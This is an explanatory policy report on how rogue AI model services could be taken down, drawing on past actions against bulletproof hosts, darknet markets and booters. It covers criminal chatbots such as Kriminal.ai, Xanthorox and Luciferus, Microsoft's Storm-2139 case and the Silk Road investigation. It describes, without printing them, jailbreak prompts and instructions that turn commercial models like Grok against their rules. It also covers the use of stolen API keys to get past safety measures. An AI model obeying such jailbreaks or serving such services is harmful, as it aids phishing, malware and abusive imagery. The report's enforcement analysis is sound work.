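# Shutting down rogue AI model services: lessons from takedowns of bulletproof hosts, darknet markets and botnets

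## What is a rogue model service, and what does a takedown involve?

A rogue model service offers access to an artificial intelligence (AI) model in breach of the law or a licensing rule. A takedown is any action meant to stop a service, such as police seizing its servers or a supplier dropping it as a customer. Most of the evidence on takedowns comes from older kinds of online crime. Over two decades, police forces, courts and technology companies have acted against criminal hosting companies, online drug markets, networks of hijacked computers and websites that sell attacks, and researchers have measured the results. How well those results predict whether a rogue model service could be shut down and kept down depends partly on how closely it resembles these earlier targets.

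### One imagined website, three possible businesses

A rogue model service might be a website where anyone can open an account, pay ten dollars a month in cryptocurrency and put questions to a powerful model that the operators have no legal right to offer. Perhaps the law requires a licence they never obtained, or perhaps the developer never released the model. The operators work from an uncooperative jurisdiction, meaning a country that will not act on foreign requests to seize servers or hand over suspects. Such a country may refuse for reasons other than corruption. *Taking Down Websites to Prevent Crime*, a 2016 study by Hutchings, Clayton and Anderson based on interviews with 24 people who work on takedowns, notes that a website can be illegal in one country but not in the country that hosts it.

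To a customer, the site looks like any other chatbot, but an investigator would want to know what system produces its answers. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model. Running the model to produce answers is called inference, while training is the earlier computation that produced the weights. The site can get its inference in three ways.

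A reseller service passes its customers' requests to another company's model and returns the answers, without holding any weights itself. The company that runs the model can close the reseller's accounts wherever the operators live, provided it can tell those accounts apart from legitimate ones.

A rented-machine service runs its own copy of the weights on somebody else's computers. The copy may be stolen, or the model may be open-weight, meaning anyone can download its weights. The model's developer has no account to close, but the owner of the computers can still switch them off if the owner knows what the machines are being used for and objects.

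An owned-hardware service runs its copy of the model on machines it bought, so it doesn't depend on a company renting it computers. The machines still need a building, electricity and an internet connection, and someone had to sell the operators the chips.

Operators could move between these arrangements. A reseller that loses its accounts might switch to an open-weight model on rented machines, which would give worse answers but leave fewer people able to interfere.

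### The businesses that supply the evidence

A bulletproof host is a hosting company that knowingly rents servers for abuse and ignores complaints. *FBI seizes 'bulletproof' hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering* (Martin, 2026) reports that one such host, Virtualine, boasted on a hacking forum about how much abuse it had ignored. According to CISA's *Bulletproof Defense* (2025), guidance from nine government agencies in six countries, these hosts increasingly resell machines and addresses leased or stolen from legitimate companies, which may not know.

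A darknet market is an online marketplace where many independent sellers offer illegal goods. Buyers reach it through software, such as Tor, that hides where its servers are. Hutchings and colleagues point out that a criminal marketplace generally keeps to a single website because its success depends partly on its reputation, whereas a phishing gang, which steals passwords through fake bank pages, can abandon hundreds of sites.

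A botnet is a network of hijacked devices that one operator controls. The operator may use it directly or rent it to others, such as spammers.

A DDoS-for-hire service, or booter, is a website that sells attacks which flood a target with traffic (distributed denial of service). *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) describes subscriptions that start at a few dollars, or around $20 a month for unlimited use, and attacks that typically last five to ten minutes. The customer needs almost no skill. Of the four trades, this is probably the one that looks most like a paid chatbot to its customers. Some booters have little attack capacity of their own and buy it from larger ones through automated requests. On the sites that police seized in 2022 and 2023, ten suppliers received 97% of those requests, so a trade with hundreds of sites can depend on very few suppliers.

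### What an online service depends on

Following a single sale from end to end helps to find weak points. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) traced sales by shops that advertise through spam. The researchers collected nearly a billion advertised links, made more than 100 purchases and recorded which company supplied each step. In one order for pills, a botnet delivered the advert and a registrar in Russia supplied the domain name. The computer that looked up the name was in China, and the one that served the shop was in Brazil. The payment page ran from an address in Turkey, a bank in Baku took the money, and the parcel came from Chennai.

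So an entire business rarely runs from an uncooperative country. The operators of the imagined model service may be out of reach while half their suppliers are not. Nearly any online service has the dependencies below, and a model service also depends on its chips and weights.

| Dependency | What it does | Who controls it | Takedown that attacks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain name | Gives customers a readable address to type | The registrar that sold the name, and the registry that runs its ending, such as .com | Suspending, redirecting or seizing the name |
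| Internet (IP) address | Gives other computers a number at which to reach the server | Regional address registries, networks that hold blocks of addresses, and brokers that lease them out | Withdrawing the addresses |
| Connection | Carries the traffic, and often filters out attacks | Upstream providers and attack-protection companies | Disconnection |
| Server | Runs the website, and the model too unless the service is a reseller | The machine's owner and the data centre that houses it | Physical seizure, or termination by the host |
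| Payment | Turns use into income | Banks, card networks, payment companies, cryptocurrency exchanges | Closing accounts, sanctions |
| Advertising | Brings in customers | Search engines, forums, chat platforms | Removing listings and adverts |

An upstream provider is the company that supplies a host's servers, addresses or connection. The number of alternatives at each link matters more than the number of links. Levchenko and colleagues found that the spam shops had the fewest alternatives at payment, where a handful of banks processed payments for 95% of the pharmaceuticals, replica goods and software on sale.

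### How each kind of takedown works

Takedowns differ in legal force as well as in target. Hutchings and colleagues distinguish takedown orders from takedown notices. A court, or in some countries the police, issues a takedown order, which binds companies within that jurisdiction. A takedown notice is a request that the recipient may refuse. Notices are far more common, and they often work because criminal use usually breaches the provider's terms of service. Police requests meet more resistance, and one British officer estimated that registrars ask for a court order in about 80% of cases.

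Takedowns are slower across borders. The same interviewees said that a formal request to a foreign police force can take three months, and that they save the procedure for cases of substantial damage or high intelligence value. That is how long it can take when the countries cooperate. Such requests do produce results. For example, Dutch police seized a server of the Italian provider Autistici/Inventati at the request of US authorities, according to CircleID's *Dutch Police Seize Italian Internet Provider's Server at US Request*. The requesting police would get nothing from an uncooperative jurisdiction, so they have to look for something the service depends on in another jurisdiction.

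The domain name is often the easiest part of a service to reach. Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network's *Effects of Actions at the DNS Level* (2020) sets out the options. A registry or registrar can lock a name, which prevents changes but leaves the site working. It can put the name on hold, so that it no longer leads to the site, or redirect visitors to another server, which is how police replace a home page with a notice. It can also transfer or delete the name. None of these measures affects the server itself, and even after a hold the site can still be reached at its numerical address. The operators lose the name their customers knew, but they can buy another.

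Withdrawing the numerical address goes a level deeper, and its legal basis is less settled. RIPE NCC, the address registry for Europe and the Middle East, lists false information and court orders among its grounds for taking addresses back. When Dutch police ordered it to lock a set of registrations in 2011, the registry sued the Dutch state. RIPE NCC's *Handling Requests for Information, Orders and Investigations from Law Enforcement* recounts that the court found the claim inadmissible on procedural grounds, without examining the legal argument. A practical difficulty is that some hosts lease addresses from brokers and go to another broker when one cuts them off, as Arnold (2025) describes in *The anatomy of bulletproof hosting*, written for the anti-spam organisation Spamhaus.

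Suppliers can choose to disconnect a service without a court order. In 2022 a public campaign pressed technology companies to drop Kiwi Farms, a forum notorious for harassment. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) reconstructs what happened. The American company Cloudflare withdrew its protection against attacks on 3 September, and a Russian competitor, DDoS-Guard, did the same two days later. In October several large networks intermittently refused to carry the forum's traffic, including at least four of the roughly 15 that form the backbone of the internet. The forum was completely offline for about a week in September and another in October. It came back after its administrator found other networks to carry its traffic.

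Seizing servers gives police evidence, which the other measures mostly do not. On 12 November 2025, Dutch police seized about 250 physical machines hosting thousands of virtual servers from a bulletproof host's racks in The Hague and Zoetermeer, according to heise's *Bulletproof Hosting Providers Targeted by Law Enforcement*. Gore-Langton (2026) reported in *Police seize dozens of servers in Limburg over cybercrime* that in October 2026 they took dozens more from a data centre in Limburg, along with information on over 3,000 customers. Seizures are possible only where police can physically enter the building.

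A service's money and publicity are easier to attack from a distance. After PayPal closed accounts linked to booters in 2017, the booters' revenue dropped significantly and they moved to cryptocurrency. Sanctions go further by freezing a target's assets and exposing banks that deal with it to penalties. Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States sanctioned the Russian host Media Land and two other companies in November 2025, without needing Russia's consent. Vu and colleagues report that Britain's National Crime Agency sent Google at least 25 removal requests in mid-2024, and that booters have since almost disappeared from search results.

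Arrest differs from other measures because it removes the person who would otherwise replace whatever was lost. The Kiwi Farms study concludes that a series of court orders against individual suppliers is unlikely to be very effective if the authorities cannot arrest or otherwise deter the people who maintain the site. This is discouraging for efforts to shut down a model service in an uncooperative country, because the country will not allow the arrests.

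### Found, stopped, and still stopped a year later

People who call a takedown a success may mean that investigators learned who runs the service or where its machines are, that customers could no longer reach it, or that it stayed down. One happens without another surprisingly often. A registrar can suspend a domain name without anybody knowing where the server is, and police can know an operator's name and home town for years without being able to act.

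Judging whether a service stays shut down requires two measurements. Return time is the time from a takedown until customers can reach the same service again. Recovery is the return of users, sales or attacks to their pre-takedown levels.

Suppose police seize the domain names of two model services, Ash and Birch, on the same day, and each had 10,000 customers a day. Ash reopens the next day under a new name, but three months later only 1,000 customers a day have found it. Birch stays offline for a month, then regains all 10,000 within a week of reopening. The action against Birch was far more successful by return time, but the action against Ash was more successful by recovery, because Ash lost nine tenths of its business while Birch lost a month's income.

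Even that may flatter the police. If 8,000 of Ash's missing customers have opened accounts at a third service, Cedar, then the number of people using a forbidden model has fallen by only 1,000. This is displacement, the move of users or sellers from a closed service to another. (Criminologists use the word more broadly, for crime that shifts to new places, targets, methods, offenders or offences.)

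Something close to the Ash case happened in December 2022, when the FBI seized the domains of 48 large booters. Vu and colleagues found that 25 of them came back, half of those within 19 hours, but the revived sites drew 80–90% fewer visits than the old ones. The other 23 never returned. The number of attacks worldwide fell by 20–40% and was back to normal after about six weeks. The market had therefore recovered even though the seized sites had not, probably through new booters or a switch to other methods. The seizures may not explain all of the drop, since attacks often decline around Christmas.

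Counting users also doesn't show which ones stayed. When Kiwi Farms returned, its activity had roughly halved, but Vu and colleagues found that about 87% of casual users had left, compared with only half of core members. This could matter a great deal for a model service if the worry is a small number of customers with a dangerous purpose, because they may be the ones who take the trouble to find the new address.

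Measuring return time also requires a judgment about whether a new site is the old service or an imitator. Sometimes the operators make the answer clear. After an earlier round of seizures, in December 2018, one booter reappeared on a domain that had been unused since June. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) reports that the researchers' old logins still worked on the new site, which ranked among the million most popular on the web within three days.

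## Which illicit model services exist, and what has been done against them?

Services like the imagined website have been on sale since at least 12 April 2023, when a seller on Hack Forums, a discussion site for hackers, advertised a chatbot called CodeGPT. Many similar products have appeared since. Most of those that researchers have examined closely were resellers, a few probably ran their own copy of an open-weight model, and none clearly ran on hardware that its operators owned. Legal action has been much rarer. Microsoft sued a group of resellers in December 2024. In June 2026 the US government seized two websites full of faked sexual images, although those sites apparently didn't offer a model.

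### The services of 2023

Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic survey of this trade in *Malla*. "Malla" is their word for a malicious service built on a language model. They searched nine underground markets and forums with 145 keywords related to language models. Only 25 of the 13,353 listings they covered, up to October 2023, advertised a malicious model service. These listings offered 14 services, mostly for writing malicious code and phishing emails, for up to $199 a month. The trade was small but growing quickly, from two listings to 12 during July and August 2023.

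The researchers also found 198 free chatbots with similar abilities on Poe and FlowGPT, two public websites where anyone can publish a chatbot that runs on somebody else's model. The ones on FlowGPT averaged about 10,600 uses each, compared with about 3,800 for a sample of popular ordinary chatbots there.

The researchers tried to obtain all 14 services and got nine, two as free samples and seven by paying. They also paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT, which were advertised as sending access by email once payment cleared, but received nothing. Some of the apparent market in criminal AI is therefore probably fraud against would-be criminals.

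Of the nine services the researchers received, CodeGPT and MakerGPT consisted of jailbreak prompts, texts that persuade a model to ignore its rules. BadGPT and XXXGPT passed requests to OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Evil-GPT and WolfGPT came as source code that called older OpenAI models, and DarkGPT and EscapeGPT showed signs of relying on OpenAI too. Only FreedomGPT appeared to use an open-weight model, a version of Meta's Llama 2 without safeguards. WormGPT, which the researchers never received, may also have used one. According to Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, it was reportedly built on GPT-J, a small open-weight model, and its creator claimed to have trained it further on malware.

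The sellers mostly used ordinary suppliers. BadGPT's website used Cloudflare, EscapeGPT ran from an IP address in Switzerland, and XXXGPT kept a demo on Poe for at least eight months, in breach of Poe's rules. Several shops accepted cryptocurrency through off-the-shelf checkout software. WormGPT's two known cryptocurrency addresses received 84 payments worth $28,325 in under eight weeks.

By March 2024 five of the nine services had stopped working, apparently without any police action. BadGPT and EscapeGPT disappeared when the sites that hosted them shut down. WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT stopped working because OpenAI retired the two old models behind them on 4 January 2024. This seems to have been a side effect of OpenAI simplifying its product range. The sellers could presumably have switched to a newer model, but they hadn't done so two months later, which suggests that the products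 weren't earning enough to be worth repairing.

Complaints achieved less. Lin and colleagues reported the free chatbots to Poe and FlowGPT in autumn 2023, but 87 of the 125 on Poe and 63 of the 73 on FlowGPT were still available in March 2024. WormGPT's seller said the service was closing because of media attention, but its shop was still online in June 2024.

### What is on sale now

The market had matured by the end of 2025, but the technology behind it had changed little. Ciancaglini and Sancho, in *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, written for the security company Trend Micro, found that most criminal services still jailbreak commercial models. They saw no home-grown model running on criminals' own infrastructure. The operators of Xanthorox, which costs $300 a month, insist that they host their own model, but the evidence pointed strongly to mainstream models from companies such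 as Google. Brand names don't reliably identify the underlying model, since many imitators have used the name WormGPT. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* describes one chatbot from February 2025 that was xAI's Grok with instructions to misbehave.

Kriminal.ai, which researchers analyzed in August 2026, is built the same way. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* describes a site on the open web, findable through Google, with a free tier and four paid ones at $12.99, $34.99, $59.99 and $99 a month. Customers pay in cryptocurrency and don't have to identify themselves. ThreatDown found that the service is a jailbreak of someone else's model, although its operators deny this on a crime forum and advertise it as an AI with no guardrails. Grok answers the ordinary chat, and two more models are supplied through OpenRouter,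 a company that passes requests on to many different models. The website runs on Google's cloud, behind Cloudflare.

The site claims more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages, or about eight messages per user. Even if those figures are true, the messages would have brought in about $1,840 at the advertised price of ten cents each. Subscriptions could bring in more, but this doesn't look like a large business.

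ThreatDown argues that the arrangement makes Kriminal resilient, because each supplier sees only its own part and a takedown would require a dozen separate complaints. This seems somewhat too pessimistic, since xAI alone could interrupt most of the service if it identified and closed the operators' accounts. The interruption could be short, because the operators might open new accounts or fall back on the models they already reach through OpenRouter. xAI has grounds to act, since its terms forbid jailbreaking and reselling. According to SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026), the suppliers had not said by 19 August whether they had acted.

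Luciferus may be a different kind of business. Markovic (2026), in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum*, reports that the security company Sophos spotted an advert for it on the Exploit forum on 24 August. The seller claimed to run a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) and offered three tiers at $35 to $75 a month. The service's website used different names for the tiers and listed lower prices, from $22 to about $47. Sophos asked the cheapest tier for a simple program to control somebody else's computer remotely, and it produced source code, which the researchers didn't run. They could not verify the seller's claim about the model, but they guess, with low confidence, that Luciferus runs on Qwen, an open-weight model family from the Chinese company Alibaba.

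If that guess is right, there is no account for a model company to close. Sellers who want to work this way can choose from thousands of models. On Hugging Face, the largest public library of models, ThreatDown counted 6,644 labelled as lacking safeguards, which users downloaded more than 22 million times in 30 days. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), which used family relationships between models as well as labels, counted more than 11,000. It also found such models inside hundreds of malicious applications. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that the site removed one model marketed for cyberattacks but left many others up. Removal wouldn't affect copies that people already have.

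Several other services are harder to classify. SC Media's *Dark web AI service abuses legitimate open-source models* describes Nytheon AI, which combines several open-weight models and may run them itself. Red Sky Alliance reports that the security company Trellix could not determine what technology is behind DarkGPT, a 2026 service.

| Service | Most likely type | Basis for the classification |
|---|---|---|
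| BadGPT, XXXGPT | Reseller (OpenAI) | Traffic and hosting page examined by Lin and colleagues |
| Evil-GPT, WolfGPT | Works like a reseller, though sold as code (OpenAI) | Source code examined by Lin and colleagues |
| FreedomGPT | Own copy, machines unknown | Link to an open-weight model, found by Lin and colleagues |
| WormGPT (2023) | Perhaps own copy, machines unknown | Creator's claim, relayed by Unit 42 |
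| Xanthorox | Reseller, despite its claims | Technical analysis by Ciancaglini and Sancho |
| Nytheon AI | Perhaps own copy, machines unknown | Use of open-weight models, reported by SC Media |
| Kriminal.ai | Reseller (mainly Grok) | Site code and the chatbot's own answers, from ThreatDown |
| Luciferus | Perhaps own copy, machines unknown | Low-confidence assessment by Sophos, reported by Markovic |
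| DarkGPT (2026) | Unknown | Trellix could not tell, according to Red Sky Alliance |

Some illicit services may run their own copy of a model. Nobody has published good evidence on whether their operators rent the machines, so it is unclear whether anyone else could switch those machines off.

### How researchers identify the model

Researchers use several kinds of evidence to identify which models a service uses, and none is conclusive alone. Some services reveal their suppliers in code that a visitor's browser downloads, or in the traffic between the browser and the site. Kriminal's code listed its suppliers by name, next to links to the pages where the operators top up their credit. Researchers can also ask the chatbot what it is, but its answer is weak evidence because operators can instruct it to say anything. Where both methods failed, Lin and colleagues used a classifier that estimates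 which model wrote a text.

In *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*, Todd treats Kriminal's link to Claude as less certain than its link to Grok. The code and the chatbot's own answers both pointed to Grok. The code also lists Claude, made by the American company Anthropic, for work on long documents, but the chatbot didn't confirm this and nothing shows how the operators would have obtained access.

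A service that uses an open-weight model such as Qwen could still be a reseller, because many legitimate companies host Qwen and charge by the request. Almost all the recent evidence comes from security companies, which sell protection against these threats and may be inclined to write up the most alarming examples. Rapid7, itself a security company, describes many of the services as short-lived, deceptive or rebranded.

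### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

Some resellers steal the access they sell. In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that strangers were using its customers' keys to make prohibited images. A key is a 52-character string that a customer's software sends with each request so that Microsoft knows whom to bill. According to Microsoft's proposed *Amended Complaint* (2025), a user typed a description of an image into a program that the group distributed. The program sent the request to a relay server, which forwarded it to Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service with a stolen key, and the image came back the same way. The group also sold access to others. Microsoft alleges that they produced thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities.

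Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139. The company sued ten unidentified people in Virginia on 19 December 2024, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that's bypassing AI safety measures*. The court issued a temporary restraining order and then a preliminary injunction, which let Microsoft seize a website that the group relied on. Masada wrote for Microsoft in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* that the seizure would also help the company collect evidence about who was behind the operation and how they made money.

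Within two months, Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) named four men who appeared to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft had also identified two people in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. Some of the information came from the group itself. After the court papers became public, members speculated in their chat channels about who the defendants were, and several suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another.

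Microsoft sued under laws that are not specific to AI. Its main claim, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is that the defendants entered its computers without authorisation. It also claims that they bypassed technical locks on copyrighted software, which the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids. Microsoft alleges at least 2,500 such violations at $200 to $2,500 each, so this claim could be worth between $500,000 and $6.25 million. Its trademark claim is based on a label that its system embeds in every image, naming Microsoft as the source. Microsoft also alleges racketeering, describing the group as a criminal enterprise built on wire fraud and the use of stolen access codes. Two other claims, under Virginia law, concern interference with Microsoft's property and contracts.

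Microsoft argued that a court in Virginia could hear its case, even against a defendant in Iran, because the group had relied on infrastructure in the state. One of the group's web addresses ended in .org and another in .net, and the registries for both endings are in Reston, Virginia. The images also passed through an Amazon computer in the state. This argument matters when defendants are in uncooperative jurisdictions, because it gives a court a reason to act against the part of a service within its reach, even if the defendants never appear.

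The lawsuit's effect is less clear. Microsoft states in the complaint that the abuse of its stolen keys would have continued past September 2024, three months before it went to court, if it had not cancelled and replaced them. It also warns that the group would probably start again if it obtained more keys, and alleges that one defendant had adapted the relay software to use what appeared to be stolen Google credentials. Microsoft describes the case as a powerful deterrent, but it cites the quarrels among members as evidence and gives no figures on how many users left or where they went.

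The criminal outcome is equally uncertain. In February 2025 Microsoft was preparing to refer the Storm-2139 case to police in the United States and abroad. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a timeline of the company's operations, mentions arrests in Nigeria over one phishing service and prison sentences in Egypt over another, but lists no arrest for Storm-2139. The timeline tags four operations as involving AI abuse, and only the one against Storm-2139 targeted a group that sold access to a model. The other three targeted sellers of phishing kits, fraudulent accounts and virtual desktops.

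### The CFAKE and SOCFAKE seizures

Press accounts differ on whether CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com generated sexual images or only published them. In *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*, the Department of Justice says the two domains published hundreds of thousands of faked pornographic images and videos of women, including politicians, journalists and royalty. Visitors could browse them by tag. The announcement does not mention a tool for making images, so on the official account neither site was a rogue model service.

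The legal basis fits that reading. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which the United States passed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish a faked sexual image of an identifiable adult without consent, if what it shows is not a matter of public concern and publishing it is meant to cause harm or does so. A federal judge found probable cause that the domains were being used for this crime and issued a warrant for what became the first domain seizure under the Act. Because the offence is publishing, it would not obviously cover a service that generates such images and sends them privately to the customer.

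The operation still shows that cooperation between countries can lead to an arrest when the suspect is in a country willing to help. Italian police told the American authorities about the site. The Americans gathered evidence and shared it with France under the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime, and the French opened their own investigation. French police arrested a suspect in Nice on 10 June 2026, the day after the seizure of the domain names, and seized cryptocurrency.

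### Is it illegal to offer a model without permission?

Neither action relied on a law about who may offer a model, and such laws are scarce. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) points out that the US executive order on advanced AI of June 2026 expressly avoids authorising a mandatory licence for developing new models. The paper surveys 40 legal instruments on AI in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping an AI system, and none fully sets out how to coordinate a stop or when the system may start again.

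Governments can still restrict access by other means. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and full access returned only on 1 July. Perez notes that the government never published the directive or stated its legal basis. The order worked because Anthropic is an American company with a lot to lose. Operators selling access from abroad to a stolen copy of the same weights would have had no reason to obey it.

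China probably comes closest to requiring a licence. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require providers of services that are open to the public and could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. They also let the regulator have non-compliant foreign services blocked inside China. Blocking protects users in China to the extent that it works, but the service keeps running elsewhere.

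The European Union's AI Act reaches further on paper, covering anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Most providers based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

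These powers are much better suited to Alibaba or xAI than to Luciferus or Kriminal. They apply to the provider of a model, and a seller who only runs or resells someone else's model is probably not its provider. Even if a rogue service counted as a provider, a fine is only useful against someone with property or business in the EU that the authorities can reach. An anonymous operator paid in cryptocurrency would presumably ignore it.

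It matters even more whether the operator is committing a crime at home. Countries usually extradite a suspect only if the conduct is a crime in both places, and many apply a similar test before searching a building or seizing a server for a foreign police force. If running the model is lawful where the operator lives, a foreign request will probably fail even if the local police are honest and willing to help. The same country can therefore cooperate reliably on one offence but not on another.

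The offence prosecutors choose could therefore decide how much help they get. Breaking into computers is a crime in most countries, so a reseller that uses stolen keys could be prosecuted almost everywhere, as could a service that runs stolen weights if prosecutors can prove the theft. A reseller that pays for its accounts but breaks the supplier's terms, as Kriminal may do, has breached a contract, which is generally a matter for the supplier rather than the police. Its operators might be accomplices to its customers' crimes, but prosecutors would have to prove what the operators knew. Someone who lawfully downloads Qwen and sells access to it without a licence that only another country requires may have committed no crime at home. The country that requires the licence would then have to work through suppliers within its borders, or persuade companies elsewhere to drop a customer who has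 broken no local law.

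## How have investigators found hidden operators and servers?

The American investigation of Silk Road, a darknet market for drugs that ran from January 2011 to October 2013, is probably the best-documented search for a hidden service. Investigators found its operator and its server separately. The operator had left his personal email address on a public forum. The server was in Iceland, and people still disagree about how the FBI found it. In other cases, investigators also used company records, test purchases, informants and wiretaps. Nearly all the evidence concerns operators whom police caught, so it can't show how many stayed hidden.

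### An email address on a forum

Silk Road ran on Tor and accepted payment only in Bitcoin. Its operator began using the name Dread Pirate Roberts around January 2012, and investigators knew him only by that alias until 2013.

Gary Alford, a tax agent assigned to the case, looked for the earliest mentions of Silk Road. According to a New York Times profile quoted in emptywheel's *The Heroic IRS Agent Story Should Raise More Questions*, he limited a Google search by date and found a post from early 2011, just before the site opened, in which someone called "altoid" asked whether anyone had seen it yet. Alford then read everything else altoid had written. Altoid had apparently deleted one message, a request for programming help, but another user had quoted it in a reply. The message gave a Gmail address made up of the name Ross Ulbricht. The Daily Dot dates the advert with that address to 11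 October 2011.

Alford had Ulbricht's name by early June 2013, but his supervisors showed little interest, and he couldn't get the subpoenas and surveillance he wanted. In July, Homeland Security agents visited Ulbricht in San Francisco about nine fake identity documents in an intercepted package, without knowing of any link to Silk Road. In early September, a colleague of Alford's reran a background check and found the record of that visit. The prosecutor then discovered that Ulbricht lived very close to where Dread Pirate Roberts had been logging in. The three-month delay seems to have happened because agencies didn't combine what they knew. The emptywheel blog speculates that others had identified Ulbricht earlier and kept quiet.

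Meanwhile, the Maryland office investigated two wrong suspects before abandoning both theories, according to *United States of America v. Ulbricht* (Lynch, 2017), the appeals court opinion upholding Ulbricht's conviction.

Investigators needed more than a name on a forum as proof, so they looked for links between Ulbricht and the alias. The Register's *Feds smash internet drug bazaar Silk Road* (2013) summarises several from the criminal complaint. Google's records showed someone had opened the Gmail account from places in San Francisco similar to those used to log in to Silk Road. Ulbricht had also asked about Tor programming under his own name on Stack Overflow, a site for programmers, before changing the account name to "Frosty".

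In September the FBI obtained court orders for pen registers, which record the addresses an internet connection contacts but not the contents of the traffic. Agents found that the times when Ulbricht was online matched the times when Dread Pirate Roberts was active on the market's forum.

### The disputed discovery of Silk Road's server

Tor hides a server's address only if the software on the server sends its traffic through Tor. In *Declaration of Christopher Tarbell*, a sworn statement, the FBI agent who led the Silk Road case attributed the discovery of the site's server to a mistake in that setup (Tarbell, 2014). In early June 2013, he and a colleague typed entries into the site's public login page and examined the data that came back. Some of it carried an IP address that belonged to no known Tor machine. When Tarbell entered that address in an ordinary browser, he saw the login page's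 CAPTCHA, the distorted letters that visitors had to copy to prove they were human.

Public records showed that the address belonged to a data centre in Iceland. The United States asked for help on 12 June, and the Icelandic police obtained the customer records and then the traffic data, which showed heavy Tor traffic reaching the server. With an Icelandic court order, they secretly copied the server on 23 July, and the FBI had the copy about six days later. The copy contained sales records, users' private messages and the site's code, which listed the addresses of other servers. One was a backup server that the FBI could search with an American warrant.

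On 28 February, the FBI had made an earlier request to Iceland about a different server in the same data centre, but the traffic data arrived only in May, when that server was nearly idle. According to his log, Ulbricht changed servers three times between March and May, each time because he believed a server's address had leaked. Even when a foreign police force is willing to help, it can be too slow to catch a target that moves every few weeks.

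Ulbricht's lawyers challenged Tarbell's account, and documents the government then had to release supported their challenge. Krebs on Security (2014) reports the analysis of Nicholas Weaver, a researcher at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley. A settings file from the seized server, last changed on 6 June, let it send Silk Road's pages only to a second machine that relayed visitors' requests. Anyone else who typed in the server's address would have got nothing, so in Weaver's view the FBI could not have seen the CAPTCHA on 11 June, the date he gives for its visit. He also read the server's logs as showing that the FBI had contacted the server directly and received a page from a database management tool instead. This would leave open how the agents knew where to look, and the FBI had kept no records of its own visits.

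The first objection depends heavily on the date of Tarbell's visit, which he gave only as "in or about early June". The settings might have been different before the 6th. The objection based on the logs is harder to answer, and nobody outside the FBI can check what happened without its records. Ulbricht's notes record several leaks, so a leak of some kind is plausible, but the one Tarbell described remains doubtful.

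The government also argued that hacking the server would have been lawful anyway, according to emptywheel's *A Remarkable Date for the Virgin Birth of the Silk Road Investigation*. The method may therefore have mattered less to the prosecution, but it matters for predicting whether investigators could find the next hidden service. Investigators can exploit a setup mistake only when an operator makes one, while an undisclosed technique for locating Tor servers might work against many sites.

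### AlphaBay's welcome message

The operator of AlphaBay made a mistake much like Ulbricht's. The market opened in September 2014 and grew to about ten times the size of Silk Road, by the FBI's estimate. In December 2014, the header of the welcome email sent to new forum members included the operator's personal Hotmail address. Police learned of this in December 2016, according to a court filing quoted in Vice's *Alleged Dark Web Kingpin Doxed Himself With His Personal Hotmail Address*. The address also appeared in messages to users who had forgotten their passwords.

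This led investigators to Alexandre Cazes, a Canadian living in Bangkok. Lawfare's *Cybercrime Roundup* explains that he had used the same address, the nickname Alpha02 and the name of his company on AlphaBay and elsewhere on the web. An American grand jury indicted him on 1 June 2017. In July investigators deliberately caused an outage on AlphaBay, and Thai police entered his home. He had been trying to restart the site, and they found his laptop open, unencrypted and logged in to the market's server as "Admin".

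Both men exposed themselves in their market's first year, when Ulbricht was looking for a programmer and Cazes was setting up a forum. Becoming more careful later didn't help, because other people already had copies of the evidence. Chance also played a part, since the AlphaBay emails had been in members' inboxes for two years before the police heard about them. A model service that began as a side project could easily leave the same kind of trail, while an experienced group might leave much less.

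### Suppliers, purchases, informants and wiretaps

Companies that provide services to a hidden site often have information about it that visitors don't. Many booters use Cloudflare to conceal where their servers are, partly so that competitors can't attack them, but Cloudflare has to know the location to pass on the traffic. Vu and colleagues mention a booter operator who was arrested in 2018 after investigators looked into his Cloudflare service, which was linked to his Google account. Kriminal.ai, the jailbroken chatbot described above, also uses Cloudflare and Google's cloud, so those companies probably hold useful records about it.

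Such records are only as accurate as the information the customer gave. In the Silk Road case, the Icelandic data centre had leased the machine to a foreign hosting company, which had leased it to Ulbricht. He had rented the backup server anonymously through another host. Investigators traced a company or a machine from each set of records, but they found the full list of servers on Ulbricht's laptop after his arrest. Payment records can supply some of the missing information. Dutch police used a Bitcoin payment to find the server of another market, Hansa, for a second time.

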